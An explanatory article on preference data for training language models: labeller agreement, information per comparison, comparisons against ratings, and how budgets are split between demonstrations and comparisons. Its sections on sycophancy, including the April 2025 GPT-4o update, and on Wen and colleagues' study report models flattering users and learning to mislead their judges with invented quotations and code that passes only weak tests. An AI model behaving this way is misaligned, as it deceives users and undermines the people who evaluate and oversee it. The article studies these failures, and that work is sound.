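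Ranking several answers gives more information than a single choice, but less than the number of pairs suggests. Four answers form six pairs, but there are only 24 ways to order them, so a ranking gives at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits rather than six.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Most bits | Bits per pair | Bits per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
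| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 0.51 | 2.05 |

Some pairs in a ranking follow from others. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. Ouyang and colleagues therefore put all the pairs from one ranking in a single training step and averaged their losses. The reward model then had to process each answer only once, so a ranking of nine answers took nine passes through the model instead of 36, one for each pair. The model also stopped overfitting.

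The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those left. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 67% for the first choice times 73% for the second, or 49%. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) cancels here too, so DPO can also learn from rankings.

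In the book project, once Wu and colleagues had enough demonstrations, further comparisons improved their model more than further demonstrations did, even though comparisons appear to carry far less information per minute of human work. Three comparisons took 5.4 minutes and carried at most 2.6 bits, or about half a bit per minute. A written summary took 6.5 minutes, so even if it carried only 200 bits, it would supply 31 bits per minute, more than sixty times as many.

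### Why one bit can be worth more than many

Most of the information in a demonstration is about the writer's wording. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' examples, a 20-year-old posts on Reddit about being "really nervous and excited" for a first date at the beach, and the human summary says "terrified". Supervised fine-tuning makes "terrified" more probable at that point and "nervous" less probable, although "nervous" is closer to the post. The loss would penalise an invented fact no more than "nervous" if the model assigned the two equal probability. Stiennon and colleagues argue for training on preferences partly because maximum likelihood does not distinguish serious errors from a choice between synonyms, and partly because it teaches the model to imitate poor demonstrations.

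When labellers compare two summaries written by the model, they judge mistakes the model actually makes. If one summary says the couple are cycling to the beach and the other says they are driving, the labeller's choice can count against the false detail. A single choice does not show which difference mattered, because the summaries will also differ in length and phrasing. Over many comparisons, the preferred summaries should tend to be the more accurate ones, while irrelevant details average out. Features that regularly accompany good answers also remain in the signal. Length was one of these for Stiennon and colleagues, and it explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over supervised training.

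Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* by restricting how much a model could change. They reasoned that in supervised training a model has to store a demonstration's incidental details along with its useful parts, while in reinforcement learning it needs room only for what affects the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems but adjusted only a handful of numbers, which controlled fixed patterns of change across the model's weights.

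| Numbers adjusted | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable parameters.

The experiment supports the idea that a sparse signal can be efficient, but it used no human comparisons. The reward was whether the final answer matched the correct one, which is far less noisy than a person's preference. Morris and colleagues also report 88.2% for the untrained model on the same problems under another setup, so some of the improvement from 76% may have come from learning the expected format. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in their original training.

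*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, makes the argument more generally. According to the essay, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers usually improves the model less than reinforcement learning does, even though every token of those answers contributes to the loss. If the method that gets more bits from the same text does worse, the extra bits are probably about the wrong things. The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. Human choices are noisier than that, so a real comparison carries less than one bit of useful information.

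### What comparisons cannot supply

A few bits can make only a small correction, so the model must already be close to the desired behaviour. The same essay argues that reinforcement learning works on language models because earlier training has supplied nearly everything else, and that reinforcement learning could not teach a model a language from scratch.

Comparisons have this limit even before training starts, because labellers can choose only among the answers they are shown. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A pair of its answers will include a correct one about 0.2% of the time, and a set of nine about 0.9% of the time, so labellers would spend nearly all their time ranking wrong answers. In principle, the formula for p* can make a rare answer thousands of times more probable, but labellers can't prefer that answer until it appears in a comparison.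 A demonstration puts the correct answer directly into the training data. Developers can also combine the two methods, as Stiennon and colleagues did by including human-written summaries in the comparisons.

A comparison records only which answer is better, so the winner may still be bad. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a model can still learn from a well-judged choice among wrong answers. However, the data doesn't show that the winner was unacceptable. Absolute ratings would add that information. Wu and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 alongside their comparisons, and a reward model trained to predict the ratings was about as accurate as one trained on the comparisons.

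### Why comparisons go stale

A comparison becomes less useful once the model stops writing answers like the ones in the pair. For example, once early pairs have taught a model to stop inventing names, more pairs about invented names teach it little, and its new answers may have faults that no labeller has seen. The reward model must then score text unlike anything in its training data, and its errors can steer the language model towards bad answers.

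Developers therefore collect pairs in rounds. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches to labellers and retraining on everything collected so far. The Llama 2 team gathered preferences in 14 stages.

Old pairs can be a bigger problem for DPO, because its basic form never scores new answers. When Rafailov and colleagues used pairs from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen answers, so that it would be more likely to write text like that in the pairs. The Qwen2 team instead sampled new answers from the current model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. This keeps the answers current without new human labelling, but the judgements are only as accurate as the reward model.

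The reinforcement learning step is even more sensitive to old answers. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them can make training collapse. Generating fresh answers for that step takes only computing time, but collecting fresh comparisons takes human labour in every round.

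## How consistent and how accurate relative judgements are

A developer who pays for fresh comparisons in every round needs people to choose the better answer most of the time. Few instructions come with an answer key, so researchers can rarely count mistakes directly. Instead, they usually measure the agreement rate, or how often two people choose the same answer from a pair. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

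### Agreement rates

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. This group came from the same suppliers but had not taken the team's screening test. The test partly measured agreement with the researchers, but it does not seem to have selected people who agree more with each other.

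Stiennon and colleagues measured almost the same rate for summaries of Reddit posts. Their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers 73% of the time. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers judged the hardest pairs (two summaries by the same trained model), to about 85%, when the most proficient judged the easiest (a model's summary and a human-written one).

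To reach that level, the team put labellers through paid training and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the remaining disagreement, because the researchers did no better among themselves. On one subset of pairs, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the labellers 77% of the time.

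An earlier OpenAI project had much more trouble getting consistent judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Two labellers picked the same summary 46% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% of the time.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered newer models and more kinds of task. Sixteen annotators with university degrees judged 1,752 pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair. An annotator's choice matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time. The rate was lowest for open questions, at 59.5%, and highest for reasoning about numerical data, at 74.3%.

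| Task | Who agreed | Agreement | Guessing | Distance covered from guessing to full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest of four story continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two labellers | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Best of four summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two labellers | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Best of four summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Two labellers | 72% | 50% | 44% |
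| Answers to varied requests (Ouyang and colleagues) | Two training labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
| Answers to varied requests (Ouyang and colleagues) | Two held-out labellers | 77.3% | 50% | 55% |
| Answers in 11 categories (Lyu and colleagues) | One annotator and the majority of three | 67.0% | 48% | 36% |

The last column puts the studies on one scale. Most of the well-prepared groups cover a little under half the distance.

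### What 72% agreement implies

An agreement rate doesn't show how often a single judge is right, but simple assumptions give an estimate. Suppose every pair has one better answer, two judges each find it with the same probability p on every pair, and their mistakes are independent. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

This gives p = 0.83, so each judge is right about 83% of the time. One label then carries

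1 + 0.83 log₂ 0.83 + 0.17 log₂ 0.17 ≈ 0.34 bits

of information about which answer is better, or about a third of what a perfect judge would supply.

The same assumptions predict how much a vote would help. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

A fourth judge should agree with this majority 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, though their fourth judge was a researcher rather than another labeller. The researcher is a fair substitute because single labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time on the same pairs.

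But voting uses labels inefficiently. A majority vote of three people on one pair carries about 0.6 bits, while the same three people judging three different pairs supply about 1.0 bits in total. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Even a label that is right only 60% of the time carries a little information, and they found that discarding the labels people felt least sure about made the reward model worse.

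The first doubtful assumption is that all pairs are equally hard. If 44% of pairs were obvious and people guessed on the rest, agreement would still be 72%, but average accuracy would be 72% rather than 83%. A majority of three would then agree with a fourth judge no more often than a single judge does, which conflicts with the observed rise to 77%. Real data probably lie between the two cases, so 83% is best read as an upper limit.

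The assumption that judges make mistakes independently is a more serious problem. Suppose that on one pair in ten, something misleads the judges in the same way, so that the worse answer gets 83% of the votes. Agreement stays at 72%, but each judge is right 77% of the time instead of 83%, and a majority of three is right 84% of the time instead of 92%. Agreement measures how consistent judges are, so it can't reveal mistakes they share.

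### Comparing answers or scoring them

Apart from cost, an older argument for comparisons is that a judge who only compares doesn't need a stable idea of what a score of 6 means. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale from choices between pairs by treating each judgement as a noisy reading of a hidden value. Some educational assessments have examiners compare pairs of essays because a strict examiner and a lenient one may give an essay different marks but still agree on which of two essays is better.

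Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as labellers got used to the changing model's output. When most scores were 7 or 8, a labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The team switched to asking labellers to choose between outputs. They report no agreement rates for the scores, so their account is based on practical experience, not measurement.

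In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) measured the difference between scoring answers and comparing them. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others saw the same answers in pairs and chose one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into preferences and checked 500 pairs.

| Result of scoring and choosing | Share of pairs |
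|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The preferences differed for about 60% of pairs, but three quarters of those cases involved a tie. Ties were common because about 80% of the scores were above 4, so two answers often got the same score. When both methods produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time.

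Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from ordinary disagreement between people. People disagreed often. One person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. The pairs for which the two methods picked opposite winners also tended to be closer, with scores differing by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the methods agreed.

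Bansal and colleagues suggest that people apply different criteria when scoring answers than when choosing between them, but their evidence is mixed. They summarize their findings as showing that people gave dense answers higher scores but preferred accurate answers in pairs. In the example they discuss, however, the people choosing preferred the dense answer and the people scoring marked it down.

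The evaluation method did affect which model looked better, as training on comparisons had an advantage only when people also evaluated by comparing. The team trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the results, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points.

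Comparisons therefore avoid drifting scales, but these results don't establish that comparisons are more accurate than scores. Ziegler and colleagues also found it hard to weigh different faults consistently, even when they did the judging themselves. They suggest asking people to describe the problems in a text instead, because two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

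### Mistakes that judges share

The labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' project agreed with each other about summaries 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time. The models trained on their choices mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. The team had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and it suspects that some of them looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. If so, they used this shortcut consistently enough for a model to learn it.

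Length can also sway judges, though people do not always favour longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that correcting for length reduced the preference for their model's summaries over human ones by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. But a longer summary can cover more of the post, so some of that preference was reasonable. Lyu and colleagues balanced their pairs so that about half of the answers were longer than the one they were compared with. Always choosing the longer answer then matched people's choices 43% of the time, and always choosing the shorter one matched 53%. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for length either. Developers can reduce the risk of length bias by balancing the pairs.

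Agreement with the user is harder to balance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a mistaken claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to record how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a formula like Bradley-Terry's, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from an answer's score.

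The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

In another experiment, crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and one that argued for it. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the crowdworkers could not look anything up and the researchers had used a reward model to pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers were also judging a reply to somebody else, so their mistakes came from persuasion or ignorance, not flattery.

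Because agreeing with a user is often right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to assess both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority view of three researchers 92% of the time. The team applied it to three sets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's.

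| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as the user | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer agreed more with the user | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
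| Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and in Anthropic's data it is weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena's data is more worrying because its voters, who had usually typed the question themselves, favoured agreement most strongly when a moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. The annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly preferred answers that pushed back. The datasets differ in their questions and answers as well as their judges, so we can't tell how much of the difference in preferences comes from the judges.

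Even a small preference in the data can have a large effect on the model when the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are correct, and a model trained on it may still learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

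OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes the company had made, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In a shorter note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

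Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. In such tests, it tracks users' button presses, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. The results suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The company later called this the wrong decision.

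A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the episode is not evidence that comparisons failed in training. But the tests that included side-by-side choices didn't reveal the problem either. Collecting the same feedback from more users would have averaged out random mistakes but not the preference for agreeable answers. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and because the company changed several things at once, it is uncertain how much the new reward contributed.

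### Models that learn to persuade their judges

The 83% estimate assumes that a judge's accuracy is fixed, but training the model being judged can lower it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge the answer or ten to judge the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The 35 people who judged the reading task were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The 10 who judged the programs were students with Python experience.

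| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

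RLHF made the judges approve more answers, but the number of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges did worse after RLHF than they would have by guessing. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs by the RLHF-trained model.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading task, the models invented authoritative-looking quotations and statistics, and they argued for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the three to five tests that judges typically wrote. One of these programs passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

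When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flaws in the reward caused the problem. But the judges assessed single answers under a time limit, and might have caught more errors if they had two answers to compare or an hour to check. The programming reward also simulated how people check code, and used no human labels. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model could make fewer mistakes but have more ways to persuade people.

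### Disagreement about values

The calculations so far assume that one answer in each pair is better, but people can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and on every pair 83% of people prefer one answer and 17% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 72% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. A majority vote corrects the 17% if they are mistakes, but if they are real preferences, it removes the minority's view while making the data look cleaner.

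Agreement rates cannot distinguish mistakes from differences in values, but other evidence can. Someone who chose by mistake may choose differently when shown the pair again, while someone with a settled preference should repeat the choice. Choices should also tend to differ between groups of people if the disagreement is over values, but not if it comes from random mistakes. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have come from oversights or unclear criteria, although people who discuss a choice may also give way to one another.

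In Lyu and colleagues' data, agreement varied with the type of request. It was above 70% for extracting information from a text and for answering questions from a supplied passage. It was below 64% for brainstorming and summaries, where people can reasonably differ about detail and tone.

The developer's instructions also settle some questions of value. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller could therefore prefer one answer during training and a different one during evaluation without making a mistake in either. The labellers also had to guess what customers wanted, because they were judging answers to other people's requests. Ouyang and colleagues so describe InstructGPT as following the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers,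 rather than human values in general.

### Unreliable demonstrations against unreliable comparisons

People who write demonstrations make mistakes too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied training when both demonstrations and comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, a small language model took the place of the unreliable person. It wrote demonstrations for a larger model, and a classifier built from the same small model chose between the larger model's answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions.

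Supervised fine-tuning still worked fairly well. The larger model did better than the small one that produced its demonstrations, though worse than when it trained on correct demonstrations. Adding DPO on the unreliable comparisons brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that was always right, DPO worked again.

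Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the constant β, which controls how far DPO lets the model move from its starting point. With a small β, the model changes a lot and learns the errors in the comparisons. A large β prevents this but also stops the model from unlearning the errors it copied from the demonstrations. With perfect comparisons, a small β was best.

They propose using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead:

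1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the instructions in the half it was not trained on.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace a demonstration when the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the data per round.
5. Fine-tune the original base model on the repaired data, and repeat.

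This method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size that the team tested. The judge's comparisons were unreliable but still necessary, because replacing demonstrations without them made the model worse. Restarting from the base model in each round also prevents the model from carrying over errors from the previous round.

The team repeated the test with people under time pressure. Workers spent a minute or two writing each of 1,000 demonstrations and under a minute on each comparison. One demonstration explained the machine-learning term "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and a worker replaced it with a model's correct explanation. GPT-4o judged that repairing the data again improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did, though this time DPO helped at first before levelling off. The results resembled those of the earlier experiments with bad demonstrations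 and good comparisons, which suggests that people in a hurry wrote poor answers but could still compare these answers fairly well.

Ye and colleagues show that training on unreliable comparisons can add very little after training on unreliable demonstrations. They did not train one model on demonstrations alone and another on comparisons alone, so their results do not rank the two kinds of data. They also tested only DPO and leave open whether RLHF with a separate reward model would fail in the same way.

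## What the same budget buys in demonstrations and in comparisons

In their book project, Wu and colleagues came close to a fair test of demonstrations against comparisons, because the same labellers produced both. Earlier results from Stiennon and colleagues were harder to interpret. Comparisons had greatly improved their model, but its demonstrations were Reddit summaries, many of them poor, so the comparisons might have helped mainly by making up for bad demonstrations.

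### Ten thousand more demonstrations, or ten thousand comparisons

Wu and colleagues ran their test on the opening passages of books, with a 6-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned three versions of it, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries written by the first two versions, making about 5,000 comparisons for the first and about 10,000 for the second. The team trained a reward model on these choices and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

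The table converts the data into hours, at the team's estimates of 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 2.3 minutes per comparison.

| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Labour | Quality of the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,083 hours | |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 733 hours | About the same as with 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 | 0 | 2,167 hours | |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,467 hours | Clearly better than with 20,000 demonstrations |

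Both mixtures took about a third less labour than demonstrations alone, and the larger one also gave a better model. A developer who already has 10,000 demonstrations could collect 10,000 more in about 1,080 hours of work, or 10,000 comparisons, which improved the model more, in about 380 hours.

Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons are more efficient than demonstrations once the model has passed a certain level of quality. They did not train a model on comparisons alone and have no data below about 5,000 demonstrations, so their test shows only how to spend the budget after that point.

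The project's other results are more mixed. On whole books, the largest model (175 billion parameters) wrote significantly better summaries after training on comparisons than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but it had also received far more data. Labellers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, which they also sometimes gave to human-written summaries, but the model's average was well below human level. More labels did not always help. The last large model the team trained was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team could not explain why. Noisy comparisons may be one cause. For the later stages of a book, labellers judged summaries of the model's earlier summaries, and they agreed with each other less when those earlier summaries were incoherent.

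### Over 1,000 training runs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) varied both the size of the budget and its split between demonstrations and comparisons. In more than 1,000 training runs, they trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and solving school mathematics problems. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 items, with demonstrations making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

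With fewer than about 1,000 items, demonstrations alone gave the best results. With more items, models generally improved as the share of comparisons rose, as long as some demonstrations remained. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 items (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) worked about as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons), so the extra demonstrations seem to have added almost nothing. In mathematics, however, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

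The comparisons in these experiments were probably cleaner than the ones a developer would buy. For helpfulness, the team used public datasets of rated answers. It took the highest-rated answer as a demonstration and paired it with the lowest-rated one to make a comparison. Such pairs leave out the close calls on which people disagree most. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, and the team kept only those with the correct final answer. GPT-4o also scored the answers used for the comparisons, with a rubric that rewarded correctness and format.

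The study has other limits. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The comparisons came from fixed datasets, so they didn't include answers from the model as it was being trained. The team trained and tested models on each task separately, whereas a general assistant has to learn to handle many kinds of request at once. The evaluation relied on GPT-4o to judge summaries and helpful answers.

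### Why preference training fails without demonstrations

Models trained without demonstrations did badly. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, the smaller ones hardly improved on any task. The larger ones eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, where style matters a lot, but made only modest progress in mathematics.

One of their test problems shows what went wrong. Gloria can buy a pair of boots or two pairs of heels. One pair of heels costs $33, the other costs twice as much, and together the heels cost $5 less than the boots, so the boots cost $33 + $66 + $5 = $104. The table gives the answers of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B to this problem, and the average length of each version's answers to 50 such problems.

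| Training | Answer to the problem | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | $200, with no working | 289 characters |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered lines that keep repeating "38 + 0", with no final answer | 568 characters |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps with one mistake, giving $94 | 426 characters |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps, giving $104 | 446 characters |

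The base model tends to answer in a few words, even when the prompt asks for numbered steps. Training on comparisons alone made it write more, but the extra text was often rambling. A thousand demonstrations taught it to show its working, and training on comparisons could then improve solutions that were already reasonable. In mathematics, spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations raised performance by 15% to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

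Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to the reference model. DPO penalises movement away from this model, which here was a base model that seldom wrote solutions step by step. This is probably only part of the explanation, because lowering β, which weakens the penalty, improved the mathematics results only slightly.

Another possible cause is the way the team made the comparisons. A Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations wrote both answers in every pair, so in most pairs both answers were probably set out in steps. One-line replies, which the base model tends to give, would then almost never appear as the rejected answer. Since the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, it can fall without making worked solutions more probable than one-line replies, whereas training on a demonstration directly raises the probability of a worked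 solution.

The run without demonstrations also cost more than it appears to, because producing the model that wrote its pairs took 1,000 demonstrations. A developer who started with only a base model would have had to collect comparisons of much worse answers.

### When the prices differ

So far, a demonstration and a comparison have each counted as one item. Raghavendra and colleagues also calculated the effect of different prices for the two, in mathematics and instruction following. Using GPT-4o had cost them $0.0023 for each demonstration in mathematics and $0.0011 for each comparison, a ratio of about 2:1, and they simulated four other ratios. In the table, half of the money buys 5,000 comparisons and the other half buys demonstrations.

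| Price of a demonstration to price of a comparison | Demonstrations for the other half | Where most of a large budget should go |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 500 | Comparisons, after some demonstrations |
| 5:1 | 1,000 | Comparisons, after some demonstrations |
| 2:1 | 2,500 | Comparisons, after some demonstrations |
| 1:1 | 5,000 | Comparisons, after some demonstrations |
| 1:5 | 25,000 | Demonstrations |

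The advice changes only when a demonstration costs much less than a comparison. This is unusual, but it could happen with long proofs, which can take more work to judge than to write. With small budgets, demonstrations were the better choice at the other cost ratios too.

Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the human labour cost of a demonstration to that of a comparison is between 2:1 and 1:1. They take a price of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration from one source and $0.67 for a comparison from a calculation by Lee and colleagues, but those prices give a ratio between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1. The book project's ratio of 2.8:1 is better evidence, and at that ratio most of a large budget should go on comparisons.

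### How much the exact split matters

A developer may not need to find the best split. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for every split that is nearly as good as the best one. If P(r) is a model's score when a share r of the budget goes on demonstrations, a split counts as near-optimal when

P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × the highest score of any split

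where ε is the loss the developer will accept. If the best split scores 80 and ε is 10%, every split that scores at least 72 qualifies.

They used the same four tasks, with budgets mostly between 5,000 and 15,000 items and Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. With ε at 10%, the near-optimal splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The near-optimal range generally widened further when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons. The team left splits with no demonstrations out of these price tests because those splits consistently did worse.

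This is compatible with the finding that a good split of 5,000 items can match a bad split of 20,000, because scores rise slowly as data grows. Suppose that quadrupling the data raises the score by 10%. A badly split set of 20,000 items that only matches a well-split set of 5,000 then scores about 9% below the best result for its size. That is near-optimal by Wang and colleagues' definition, even though a good split would have achieved the same score for a quarter of the money.

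For helpfulness with Llama models, an even split came within 5% of the best score in only 20% of cases. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest trying five splits on the smallest model of a family and using the middle of the near-optimal range for the large model. Splits chosen this way came within 5% of the best score in 94.3% of cases. Training the small model five times costs about $2 in computing.

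The method saves computing, which is cheap, and is most useful when the data already exists. Its five trials each use the full budget, and they include one on demonstrations alone and one on comparisons alone. A developer with money for 10,000 items would therefore need 10,000 of each kind, twice as many as it can afford. Trials with less data would cost less but could point to the wrong split, because the best split changes with the size of the budget.

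A short supervised stage followed by a longer second stage also worked well in biology. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 models on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. For a fixed budget, brief supervised fine-tuning and a larger share of reinforcement learning gave the best balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems. The rewards depended on success at the task, so this result supports the order of the stages but is not evidence about the value of human comparisons.

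### When a small set makes a model worse

On a small budget, demonstrations may be the best thing to buy and still help little. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of spending different sums on human comparisons, at an estimated $1.30 each. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers and then applied DPO to the pairs, so every comparison also supplied a demonstration. An AI judge compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries that people had preferred.

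Two of the three base models could barely summarise at the start. They hardly improved with up to $1,000 of data and improved sharply only at $13,000. The third, Qwen2.5-7B, was already fairly good at summarising, and small amounts of data made it worse.

| Comparisons | Cost | Qwen2.5-7B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
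| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

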